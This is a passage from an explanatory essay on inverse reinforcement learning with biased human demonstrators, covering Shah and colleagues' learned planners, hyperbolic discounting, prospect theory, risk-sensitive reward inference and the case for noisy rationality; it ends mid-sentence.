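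Known rewards are hard to obtain. Shah told Filan that the version with known rewards is unrealistic in practice but useful for intuition. Filan thought it slightly less unrealistic, because experimenters can pay people in lottery tickets. If someone wants to win the lottery, two tickets are exactly twice as good as one, which isn't true of money. But this works only for people who weigh probabilities correctly, and misjudging probabilities is one of the biases the observer is trying to learn.

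### Algorithm 2: start from an optimal planner

Algorithm 2 needs no known rewards:

1. Generate random environments and rewards, and compute the optimal policy for each.
2. Run Train-Planner on these simulated demonstrations, so that the network learns to plan almost optimally.
3. Run Train-Reward on the real demonstrations with this planner, to get a first estimate of the rewards.
4. Run Train-Jointly on the real demonstrations, starting from the weights found in step 2 and the rewards found in step 3.

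The first three steps amount to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with an optimal demonstrator. Only the last can pick up a bias.

Suppose the observer starts with $g = 0.9$ and watches the same woman at two junctions. Each junction is next to a branch of the sandwich shop, whose value stays at 7 to keep the arithmetic short. The noodle bar is one block farther away than the sandwich shop at the first junction and two blocks farther at the second. She chooses the noodle bar 50% of the time at the first and 11% at the second. With $g = 0.9$, no single value for the noodle bar fits both percentages. The best compromise is 7.2, which predicts 38% and 24%. Step 4 then lowers $g$ and raises the noodle bar's value until they reach 0.7 and 10, which give the right prediction at both junctions.

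If the observer had seen only the first junction, a value of 7.8 would have fitted perfectly in step 3. The gradient would have been zero, so step 4 would have left the planner unchanged. Algorithm 2 can learn about a bias only from behaviour that is not optimal under any rewards.

A VIN can in principle carry out value iteration exactly, so Filan asked why Shah had trained the network to be optimal when he could have set the weights by hand. Shah had once worked out such weights to find out why his network was learning badly, and discovered that it needed an extra convolution layer in the part that handles the reward. But his hand-set weights gave the best action only a slightly higher value than the alternatives, such as 3.3 for "up" against 3.25 for "left". A softmax turns these values into nearly equal probabilities, so the network had a high loss.

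The trained starting point is not quite optimal either. Shah thought his network's planning horizon was too short for optimal planning, since it ran only 10 iterations on 14×14 grids. Algorithm 2 therefore starts from a planner that is already a little short-sighted, and may underestimate how short-sighted a demonstrator is.

### How strongly the starting point holds

The loss in step 4 doesn't favour near-optimal planners. Assumption 2a is used only to choose where gradient descent starts. Shah reasoned that a network that starts at the optimum and makes only the changes needed to fit the behaviour probably won't end up far away. The starting point therefore acts as a soft prior, a preference for near-optimal planners that enough evidence can override.

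Filan objected that the strength of this prior depends on how long the training runs and how big its steps are. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that the loss is a bowl with its lowest point at $g^*$ and curvature $h$. After $n$ steps of size $\eta$ from a starting value $g_0$, gradient descent has reached

$$g_n = g^* + (1 - \eta h)^n\,(g_0 - g^*)$$

With $g_0 = 0.9$, $g^* = 0.7$ and $h = 1$, the same demonstrations give different planners:

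| Step size | Number of steps | Learned $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.70 |

Filan would have expected a penalty on the distance between the learned weights and those of the optimal planner. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}(g - g_0)^2$ to the loss moves its lowest point to

$$g = \frac{h g^* + \lambda g_0}{h + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ this is 0.77, regardless of the step size or how long training continues after it settles. The researcher sets the strength of the prior directly by choosing $\lambda$.

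Shah replied that initialisation was simply the first approach that had occurred to him, and that it seemed to work reasonably well. He didn't think he had ever considered regularisation, as this kind of penalty is called, but agreed that it seemed better because it would be easier to control. He was warier of an explicitly Bayesian method, which would require someone to design a space of possible planners. Filan pointed out that regularisation is secretly Bayesian anyway. (A quadratic penalty is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on the optimal planner.)

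In both formulas, if the demonstrations don't favour any value of $g$, the curvature $h$ is zero and $g$ stays at 0.9, however long training runs. So when several combinations of planner and rewards explain the behaviour equally well, the prior's starting point can lead the observer to a sensible one. Without such a starting point, Shah and colleagues recovered almost none of the available reward. When the curvature is large, the demonstrations soon override the prior. Filan's criticism matters most for biases that have only a weak effect on the data, because whether the observer finds them can depend on how long training runs.

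### Mistaken beliefs

Filan also objected that the method assumes the demonstrator has an accurate picture of the environment and plans badly with it, whereas much of what psychologists call bias consists of wrong beliefs about the world. Shah replied that bias in planning was the kind he had some idea how to handle. He added that a false belief can count as part of the planner, if the planner first distorts the true environment and then plans in the distorted version. The planner that kept its dry-floor filters in the icy corridor is an example.

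Filan doubted that people have an exact model of the world in their heads, and Shah agreed. Shah also said that the stand-in for a world model in his experiments was limited. The transition rules were the same in every environment, and the network could learn one warped version of them.

A planner $D(w, r)$ that applies a fixed distortion can represent someone who always overrates their chances, but not someone who has missed a piece of news. Suppose the restaurant closed last week, and the woman, who hasn't heard, walks past the café to a locked door. $D(w, r)$ takes in the true environment, in which the restaurant is closed, so it could reproduce her walk only by ignoring closures. It would then mispredict her whenever she had heard the news. Her beliefs depend on what she has observed, which is not an input to $D(w, r)$.

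Shah and colleagues suggested inferring beliefs in future work, possibly with Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet, a network named after "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. The first of its three parts condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers describing the agent's character. The second estimates the agent's present state of mind from the current episode so far. The third combines the two to predict what the agent will do next. Because the network trains on many agents, its weights capture what they have in common, while the character numbers capture what is particular to each agent.

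Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the ToMnet on false beliefs with a version of a classic experiment on children. An agent saw the object it wanted, then had to go elsewhere before coming back for it. Sometimes the objects swapped places in the meantime. If the agent was too far away to see the swap, it headed back to the old location. The ToMnet's input covered the whole maze, yet it predicted that the agent would make this mistake. It predicted the same pattern even when its training included no swaps. To get it to state the agents' beliefs, the researchers had to train it on agents that reported their beliefs at every step, and they doubted that this would scale to the real world.

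### Predicting people without knowing what they want

A ToMnet can predict an agent's behavior without inferring its reward function. In one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave a fifth of the agents a very large penalty for moving, so these agents usually went for the nearest object. The network could identify such an agent from a single episode. A short-sighted agent that never considered distant objects would follow much the same paths. Predicting either agent doesn't require distinguishing an aversion to moving from an inability to plan far ahead. The distinction matters for an assistant that could fetch the distant object, because only the short-sighted agent might be settling for something it wants less.

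*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) learns a demonstrator's whole decision procedure as a computer program. A language model writes many short Python programs that could explain the observed actions, and Bayesian inference weights them by how well they predict those actions. After seeing only a little of people's behaviour in a gridworld, the method predicted their moves about as accurately as other people did. This is a strong response to the worry that learned models need too much data. But a program such as "wait for the green light, then go" does not separately represent what the person wants.

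Methods that try to recover goals bring in outside information, as Assumptions 2a and 2b do. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains its network on a fixed list of intentions, such as picking up an onion in a cooking game, and the game supplies the correct labels. In *MetaMind* (2026), an agent infers another agent's goals and beliefs, then checks whether it would have acted the same way with those goals and beliefs.

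Shah told Perry that people seem to do something similar. They use their own way of thinking as a stand-in for the other person's planner and ask what they would have wanted if they had acted that way. This doesn't require similar tastes, since someone who can't dance can still tell that a hip-hop dancer probably enjoys it. It works less well between cultures. Shah, who has lived in India and the United States, said that Americans often struggle to understand how Indians see family expectations. The check in *MetaMind* should likewise become less reliable the more the other agent's planning differs from its own.

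Shah and colleagues also proposed learning a prior over planners from many demonstrators, so that an observer would need less data about each new one. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already introduced a related method for rewards, which learns from many tasks which rewards are likely and can then infer the reward for a new task from one or a few demonstrations. But a prior over rewards doesn't describe the mistakes people tend to make. The ToMnet comes closer to a prior over planners because its prior covers everything about how agents behave, though it doesn't separate how they plan from what they want.

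The most direct successor to Algorithm 1 does not use a planner. Algorithm 1 learns how rewards lead to behaviour, then works backwards from behaviour to rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues use the same kind of data, behaviour paired with known rewards, to train a network that infers rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that with unlimited data, and under some technical conditions, the network infers rewards as accurately as the behaviour allows. On Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, it matched or beat Algorithm 1 for every type of demonstrator. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that Algorithm 1 loses accuracy by approximating the demonstrator with a VIN before inferring rewards.

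They also tested it on simulated robot arms. In one task, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. In an easier task, the demonstrator circled a point away from the goal, and the figures were 93% and 96%. Standard imitation methods left the robot no closer to the goal than where it started, or further away. Heavy random noise did more harm than consistent errors. These results are good evidence for the central idea of learning biases from data, because they show that an observer who has learned a consistent error can undo it, even when the error is strange.

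The method still needs known rewards, and the demonstrators must behave the same way in training and in use, so it keeps Assumption 2b and a version of Assumption 1. It also doesn't produce a planner that someone could examine to identify the bias.

### Shah's change of mind

When Shah began this work, he believed that a superintelligent system would act as if it were maximising some utility function (in this setting, much the same as a reward function), so the task was to give it the right one. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), he describes the aim as inferring from human behaviour a utility function that is safe to maximise, and lists his own method as one that makes weaker assumptions than noisy rationality.

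By the end of that year, before the paper had appeared at a conference, he had become less optimistic, partly because of the research itself. He told Perry that the results were "somewhere in the middle, maybe more on the negative side". His larger doubt was that, even if the inference succeeded, human behaviour today contains little information about what people would want in a very different future. For instance, if software could copy people and every copy had a vote, one person could decide an election by making millions of copies. A machine that kept maximising the values inferred today would go wrong in ways nobody could predict.

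In 2020 Shah told Filan that he was "not at all convinced" the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence. By then he favoured systems that try to help, ask questions when they are unsure and keep checking their plans with people. For example, an assistant designing a city would read books, survey the future residents and report back, because watching one person go about their day reveals little about what makes a good city. Filan guessed that inferring goals from behaviour might be a fifth of what such a system does, and Shah thought it would be much less. Shah still believed that such systems would have to account for human biases at some point, but he thought it mattered less whether they could learn those biases from data.

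Most of these doubts are about what a machine should do with an inferred reward, and they would apply equally if the reward were inferred by assuming that the demonstrator discounts hyperbolically or is noisily rational. They weaken the case for inferring one reward function and maximising it indefinitely, but they aren't reasons to prefer an assumed planner to a learned one.

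## The case for formulas from behavioural economics

The positive case for an assumed planner is that psychologists and economists, after decades of experiments, can describe several common biases with short formulas. One number measures how steeply someone devalues the future, and another measures how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. An observer who starts from these formulas has only a few numbers to estimate, so a little behaviour may be enough. People can also understand and check these numbers, for example by saying whether they really would take half as much money to avoid a month's wait, which they can't do with the filter weights of a value iteration network.

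Some of these numbers are quick to measure. *Impaired Decisional Impulsivity in Pathological Videogamers* describes a standard questionnaire with 27 questions such as "Would you prefer £14 today, or £25 in 19 days?" The answers determine $k$ in the formula $V = A/(1+kD)$, where $V$ is the present value of an amount $A$ that arrives after a delay of $D$ days. Someone with a $k$ of about 0.041 would value the £14 and the £25 equally, so taking the £14 implies a higher $k$.

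Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, used an algorithm that adapts the questions to the person's earlier answers. They tested it on students, patients with a substance use disorder and online workers. In all three groups, 10 to 20 questions gave a discount rate in under two minutes, with a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, meaning that people got nearly the same rate when they took the test again. This reliability doesn't establish that the rate also describes choices outside the test, such as what to have for lunch.

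### Hyperbolic discounting

In standard planning, each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor $\gamma$. This is exponential discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at a delay of $d$ steps is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

With $k = 1$, the first step of waiting halves the reward's value, but going from nine steps to ten lowers the remaining value by only 9%. Because the curve is steep at first and then flattens, a hyperbolic discounter can make a plan and later abandon it, even though nothing has changed except the time.

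Suppose a donut is worth 10 and a café meal is worth 18, but the meal always arrives two steps later than the donut.

| Discounting | Delays (donut, meal) | Donut | Café meal | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, $k=1$ | 3 and 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Café meal |
| Hyperbolic, $k=1$ | 1 and 3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Donut |
| Exponential, $\gamma=0.9$ | 3 and 5 | 7.3 | 10.6 | Café meal |
| Exponential, $\gamma=0.9$ | 1 and 3 | 9.0 | 13.1 | Café meal |

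The hyperbolic discounter prefers the meal from a distance but switches to the donut when it is one step away. The exponential discounter never switches, because the meal is worth 1.8 × 0.9² = 1.46 times as much as the donut, however far away both are. A more impatient exponential discounter, with $\gamma = 0.7$, would prefer the donut at every distance. Impatience alone therefore can't explain why someone sets out for the café and ends up with a donut.

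Economists often use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It keeps exponential discounting but also multiplies every reward that isn't immediate by the same present-bias factor. If that factor is 0.5 and there is no other discounting, a donut now is worth 10, and a meal two steps later, which would be worth 18 if it were immediate, is worth 9. If both are in the future, they are worth 5 and 9. A factor of 1 means no present bias, so the formula also covers people without it.

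Many people are present-biased. In a 2026 experiment in rural China, *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* compared people's choices between today and one month from now with the same choices between six and seven months from now. Among people in Yunnan whose answers were consistent, about half showed present bias over money, and about 40% showed it over health. An observer who assumed that everyone in this group was present-biased over money would be wrong about half of them, so the observer has to estimate the present-bias factor for each person, and perhaps for each kind of decision.

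### Naive and sophisticated planners

Planning depends on what someone prefers at each moment and on what they expect to prefer later, and the discount formula determines only the first. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) compares two simulated people who discount hyperbolically. Alice is naive, meaning she assumes her future self will value things as she does now, while Beth is sophisticated, meaning she correctly predicts her own changes of mind.

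Alice and Beth would both rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a donut shop, but the shortest route to the café passes the shop. Alice takes that route and ends up in the donut shop. This is strange whichever place she prefers, since another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. Beth avoids the temptation by taking a longer route to the café.

At the start, the donut is three steps away and the meal five, so their values in the table are 2.5 and 3.0. The choice between them comes two steps later, outside the shop, when the donut is worth 5.0 and the meal 4.5. Alice predicts that choice from the starting values, so she expects to walk on, but she goes in when she gets there. Beth predicts it from the later values, so she knows that the short route leads to the donut, which is worth 2.5 to her at the start. If a detour gets her to the café one step later than the short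 route would, the meal is worth 18/7 = 2.57 at the start, and she takes the detour. If the detour adds two steps, the meal is worth only 2.25, and she knowingly heads for the donut.

Evans and colleagues write both planners as a pair of equations that refer to each other. In the notation used so far, $C(a;s,d)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$, evaluated from a distance of $d$ steps:

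$$C(a;s,d) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,EU_{s,d}[a]\right)$$

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\right]$$

The first equation is noisy rationality. The second adds the discounted reward for this action to the expected value of everything that follows, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the next action. The two planners differ only in how they predict $a'$. Alice draws it from $C(s',d+1)$, which keeps counting the delay from today. Beth draws it from $C(s',0)$, which resets the delay to zero, as it will be when she makes that choice. Both use $d=0$ when they act.

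### Inferring wants and biases together

Observers don't have to know in advance whether they are watching an Alice, a Beth or someone with no such bias. Evans and colleagues treat the type of planner as one more unknown, alongside the rewards, the person's beliefs about the environment, the discount rate $k$ and the noise level $\beta$. With $\theta$ for the whole set, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

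The model starts with a uniform prior over values within fixed limits. For every combination of values on a grid, it computes the probability of the observed actions and weights the combination by that probability.

Alice's failed trip helps an observer infer how much she values the meal. Suppose the observer knows that $k=1$, that a donut is worth 10 to her and that she is naive, and ignores noise. She set out for the café, so the meal must be worth more than 15, because at 15 its discounted value, 15/6, would only equal the donut's 2.5. She gave in outside the shop, so the meal must be worth less than 20, because at 20 its discounted value there, 20/4, would equal the donut's 5. Beth's one-step detour narrows the range to between 17.5 and 20. Below 17.5 the detour wouldn't have been worth it, and above 20 Beth would have trusted herself to walk past the shop. When $k$ is also unknown, the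 range is wider, because a better café and a stronger temptation can offset each other.

Beliefs are a separate unknown in this model, so it can represent someone who hasn't heard that a restaurant has closed. Evans and colleagues model the person as assigning a probability to each possible state of the world and updating these probabilities after each observation. In one version of Beth's trip, a noodle shop on her route is closed. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café after finding the shop shut. The model allows both explanations and gives the noodle shop a high reward only if she probably thought it was open.

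In one example, a person makes three trips, two to the donut shop and one to the café. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the café trip involved the same long detour as Beth's, and someone who liked donuts best would have had little reason to make it. Counting visits alone would suggest that the person prefers donuts.

A simplified calculation with invented probabilities shows how one trip can outweigh two as evidence. Suppose a café-lover who struggles with temptation would make each donut trip with probability 0.6 and the detour with probability 0.2. The probability of all three trips is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.072. A donut-lover would make each donut trip with probability 0.9 but the detour only by accident, with probability 0.06, which gives 0.049. If the two types were equally likely at first, the probability that the person is a café-lover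 is now 0.60. Cutting the chance of the accidental detour to 0.02 raises this to 0.82. Similarly, Evans and colleagues' 0.59 rises as they lower the prior probability of high noise. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and must treat the detour as noise.

An estimate of $k$ can also help an assistant decide what to do. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) simulates a hyperbolic discounter who asks a self-driving car to help them eat healthily. The passenger can take over the wheel, but this takes effort. The car is not given $k$ or the amount of effort. At first it takes the shortest route to the vegan restaurant, and the passenger takes over to stop for a doughnut. It then switches to a detour that is two steps longer but avoids the doughnut shop, and the passenger lets it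 drive. This works only if taking over requires moderate effort. If it requires almost none, the passenger always gets the doughnut.

In a second simulation, the simulated person overestimated how often certain moves would fail, and the assistant worked out their mistaken beliefs within about 10 steps. These are easy cases, because the simulated people followed the same formulas the assistant used to model them.

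### Comparing the model with human observers

Evans and colleagues tested their model by asking people to explain the same trips. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the traveller knew the area and had chosen the café twice before. They then rated four explanations of either Alice's trip or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above alternatives such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

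In the second experiment, people had no information about the traveller's tastes or knowledge and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's trip and 40 for Beth's. False beliefs and plain preferences now came up more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains these trips only within a narrow range of rewards. People and the model agreed on the three best explanations for each trip.

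The third experiment showed 50 people the three trips with two donuts and one café meal. Of these people, 54% thought the traveller preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. But the margin of error was 7 points, so the true share could be slightly under half. The two figures also measure different things, since 54% is the share of people who gave that answer and 0.59 is the model's confidence in it.

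These experiments are good evidence that the model explains behaviour much as people do. They can't establish that the explanations are true, because Alice and Beth are drawings on a grid and have no real preferences to check the explanations against. If people see temptation where there is none, a model that matches their judgements will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work.

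### Prospect theory

Hyperbolic discounting describes choices over time. For choices that involve risk, the best-known formulas come from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979 and later revised as cumulative prospect theory. The revised version distorts both the size of each outcome and its probability. The value function handles the sizes:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\mu} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\nu} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

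The formula measures gains and losses from a reference point, such as what the person has now. The exponents $\mu$ and $\nu$ are between 0 and 1, so the difference between 100 and 200 feels larger than the difference between 1,100 and 1,200. The number $\lambda$ measures loss aversion. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are equal and $\lambda$ is 2, a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

A second formula turns each probability $p$ into a decision weight:

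$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\left(p^{c}+(1-p)^{c}\right)^{1/c}}$$

At $c=1$ the weights equal the true probabilities. When $c$ is between about 0.3 and 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. At $c = 0.61$, a 5% chance counts as 13%, and an 80% chance counts as 61%. The value of $c$ can differ between gains and losses. When an option has several possible outcomes, the theory ranks them and applies $w$ to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least 50.

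*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between 100 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 130. The gamble is worth 104 on average, but people tend to take the certain 100. Under prospect theory with $\mu=0.88$ and $c=0.61$, the certain 100 has a value of about 58 and the gamble about 44, so the theory predicts that choice. If the rewards are the dollar amounts, noisy rationality can't predict that people are more likely to take the certain 100, because it always gives the option with the higher average at least a 50% chance.

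An observer could keep the ordinary planner and put the bias into the reward, for instance by making the second hundred dollars worth less than the first. That can explain a dislike of gambles, but not a famous result by Daniel Ellsberg, which Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) describe in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People strongly prefer the first urn when offered ten dollars for drawing a red ball, and they still prefer it when the ten dollars is for a black ball. The first choice implies that they think fewer than half the balls in the second urn are red, and the other implies that they think fewer than half are black. No reward for winning ten dollars makes both choices optimal, so the bias has to be in how people handle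 the probabilities.

### Risk formulas in robots and cars

Kwon and colleagues tested prospect theory on a decision that a self-driving car might need to predict. They asked 30 people to imagine driving back a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and cost them less. The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time. The researchers also varied how much people knew about these odds and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide.

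Most people stopped in every condition, which was the best choice when the light usually turned red but not when it rarely did. When the chance of a red light is 5%, accelerating costs only 25 dollars on average. Someone who treats 5% as 13% estimates this cost at about 66 dollars, and will stop if the charge for being late is less than that. People chose the better option 93% of the time when the average payoffs were far apart, so this bias matters mainly when the payoffs are close.

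The prospect-theory model matched people's choices better than noisy rationality when the light rarely turned red, and about equally well when it usually did. However, Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the same choices they had fitted it to. This guaranteed the prospect-theory model some advantage, because it has six adjustable numbers and the noisily rational model has one. They acknowledge that the extra numbers could lead to overfitting when data are scarce.

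Their experiment with a robot arm is stronger evidence, because it measured whether the model made the robot more useful. Ten participants each worked with the robot to stack cups into one of two towers. The stable tower never fell and earned 20 points. The other earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that assumed noisy rationality predicted that they would build the unstable one, and it often reached for a cup the person wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants rated it as more efficient, though their overall preference for it was weak.

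The people who built the stable tower gave up one point out of 21 on average, which may have been reasonable if they wanted to avoid seeing a tower fall. In that case, prospect theory helped the robot by describing what people wanted, even though the formula represents their choice as a distortion. The experiment can't show whether the choice reflected a preference or a distortion. The robot already had the points and the probabilities, so it only had to learn how people respond to risk, not what they were trying to achieve.

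Other researchers have tried to infer the goals as well. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) uses gradient descent to fit a model of a risk-sensitive decision-maker to observed behaviour. The model uses formulas from behavioural economics. Ratliff and Mazumdar demonstrate the method on a gridworld and on a model of ride-sharing passengers responding to price changes, built from a company's prices and travel times. Singh and colleagues object that the method requires specifying in advance which risk measure and form of utility function the person uses, and that both are hard to choose for a new application.

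Their own approach keeps the idea of an explicit risk model but doesn't commit to one formula. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, and Singh and colleagues extended it to longer plans and a realistic driving simulator. They assume that the driver considers a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible probabilities and plans for the worst of them:

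$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_i q_i Z_i$$

Here $Z_i$ is the cost if event $i$ happens, and $q_i$ is its probability. If the set contains only the true probabilities, the formula gives the ordinary average cost. The larger the set, the more cautious the driver can be.

In the simulator, ten people had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car kept going, sped up, slowed down or changed lanes. Drivers knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After they had practised for a minute, the model was trained on one minute of their driving and tested on another. The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better for all ten drivers than a model that assumed drivers minimise average cost. Its errors were between 3% and 22% lower, with an average reduction of about 11%, and the largest gains were for the most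 cautious drivers.

The fitted set of probabilities is easy to interpret. One very cautious driver stayed about six car lengths back and drove as if the leader would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3. Suppose following closely carries a penalty of 10 if the leader brakes and 0 otherwise, while hanging back always carries a penalty of 4. At the true probability, following closely has an average penalty of 3 and is the better choice. At 0.85, its average penalty is 8.5, so this driver hangs back. An observer who assumed the driver was acting on the true probability would have to conclude that the driver cared less about keeping up, or more about collisions, than they really did.

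The inferred rewards of another cautious driver changed in this way. The risk-sensitive model put 64% of the weight on not falling too far behind, and the average-cost model put 23% on it. This driver's true weights are unknown, but the instructions were to follow as closely as possible, which fits 64% better. For the very cautious driver, the two models inferred similar weights, and nearly all the improvement came from the distorted probabilities.

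One minute of driving data was sometimes too little to fit the risk-sensitive model well. At a few moments, it predicted this driver's behaviour less well than the average-cost model did, and Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting. The cars were far apart at those moments, so the error mattered less.

### Estimating biases from everyday decisions

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, questionnaires and small laboratory tasks. Economists have also fitted explicit models to major decisions in ordinary life, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. As with the woman's 100 lunches, the observer infers differences in value from how often people choose each action. According to Rawat and Rust, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used this inference in 1993 to avoid re-solving the whole planning problem for every candidate reward, which made larger models practical.

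Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, extended Hotz and Miller's method to people who are present-biased and may be naive about it. They applied it to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, where the inconvenience comes now and any benefit comes later. A naive woman might put it off each year while expecting to go the next. Fang and Wang found evidence of both present bias and naivety. Their results support the formulas with evidence from real health decisions, which Evans and colleagues' experiments couldn't provide.

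Economists can also estimate mistaken beliefs if they already know what people want. Rawat and Rust cite a study of where professional tennis players choose to serve. It assumes a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. With the reward fixed, economists can infer from the serves how likely the player thinks each direction is to succeed. The study concludes that distorted beliefs explain the players' suboptimal serving. Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1 also learns the planner where the reward is known, but the tennis study estimates beliefs that a coach could check against match records.

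The field also offers a demanding test of fitted models. Rawat and Rust describe studies in which researchers fitted a model to the untreated group in a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change. A reward function has to pass this kind of test if an assistant is to use it in a new environment. These results support explicit models of choice in general more than any particular formula for bias. Most work in the field still assumes that people optimise and hold correct beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that there is relatively little research on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether their mistakes come from poor optimisation or from false beliefs.

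### When the formula is for the wrong bias

The main objection to this approach is that an observer who has to choose a bias may choose the wrong one, which is why Shah and colleagues learn the planner. Suppose Beth doesn't particularly like donuts. She took the long route because she wanted noodles and didn't know that the noodle shop was closed. An observer whose only formula is hyperbolic discounting will conclude that she was resisting a donut. With the numbers used earlier, it will also conclude that the café meal is worth at least 1.75 times as much to her as the donut, and that precision makes the mistake look more trustworthy than it is. An assistant with this model would steer her away from donut shops, when she only needed to know that the noodle shop was closed.

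The objection is strongest against a single formula that the observer fixes in advance. Evans and colleagues' model includes false beliefs as well as temptation, so it would still allow for the noodle explanation. It also allows for people with no time inconsistency, and observing more behaviour can make that possibility more probable. An observer who assumes noisy rationality instead of a specific bias has the same problem, because noisy rationality is also a formula about how people make mistakes. That observer would have misread all three of the person's trips. How much harm a wrong formula does depends on the bias and the task, and researchers have measured this in simulations.

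Including more formulas can't help with a bias that nobody has described. If Beth had an unfamiliar planning habit, the model would divide probability among the explanations on its list, even if all of them were wrong. The formulas do seem to miss some regularities, since neural networks trained on many human choices can predict people's choices better than prospect theory does. Researchers keep adding to the list. For example, Rawat and Rust mention a model of YouTube commenting in which attention has a cost, and the observer infers that cost together with the reward.

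A longer list of biases also makes inference harder. Evans and colleagues could check every combination of values because their world was a small grid with a few restaurants. Each added bias multiplies the number of combinations, and each combination requires computing the person's plan again. An added bias also gives another way to explain the same behaviour. Temptation, a closed noodle shop and a fondness for long walks all fit Beth's detour, and each implies something different about what she would like for lunch.

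## The case for assuming noisy rationality

If a longer list of biases makes inference harder, an observer can avoid listing any by assuming noisy rationality. This model assumes only that people take better actions more often, and it has one parameter to set, $\beta$. In a 2020 interview with Shah, Filan argued that the many strange ways in which people go wrong seem like a reason to choose the model that assumes least about their mistakes. Shah replied that the model that assumes least picks actions at random, and an observer who believed it could never learn what anyone wants. But Shah, who had led the main attempt to learn the planner instead, said he now "mostly" agreed with Filan. He thought a model needs to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and that noisy rationality is a reasonable way to do both.

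Even critics of the formula grant that it also has practical advantages. Laidlaw and Dragan note that models of this kind often need little data and carry over to new environments more easily than models that imitate behaviour. An assistant that already knows most of the reward can use the formula to work out which of several goals a person is pursuing from only the person's actions in that one task.

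Shah's two requirements are close to an exact mathematical condition. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who assumes noisy rationality while the person follows some other rule. They prove that the observer is guaranteed to infer a reward with the right optimal policies if and only if the person's rule, whatever the reward, gives every action a nonzero probability and the best action the highest. The theorem assumes unlimited data, finite numbers of states and actions, and an observer who knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. It covers only the environment in which the observer watched the person.

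Suppose a restaurant is worth 9 to someone, a café 8 and a sandwich bar 5, and they choose the restaurant on 50% of days, the sandwich bar on 30% and the café on 20%. No value of $\beta$ produces these percentages. The observer will wrongly conclude that the sandwich bar beats the café, but an assistant that acts on the inferred reward will still go to the restaurant. The observer can be sure of ranking all the options correctly only if the person is noisily rational, though a wrong $\beta$ does no harm. An observer who assumes perfect planning can't tolerate any misspecification.

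So the defence depends on how often people's most frequent choice is also their best one. The short-sighted woman always turns left, even though that isn't her best choice. In Kwon and colleagues' cup-stacking experiment, people usually built the lower-scoring tower, which wasn't their best choice either if points were all they wanted.

### Where the formula comes from

The exponential in the formula can look arbitrary, but researchers have derived it from two different starting points.

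Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought the principle of maximum entropy to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

It is zero for someone who always does the same thing and highest for someone who chooses at random. Suppose the observer knows how much value a person's choices earn on average, and nothing else. Many policies earn that average. The principle tells the observer to assume the least predictable of them, because any other would contain a pattern for which there is no evidence. Finding it amounts to maximising

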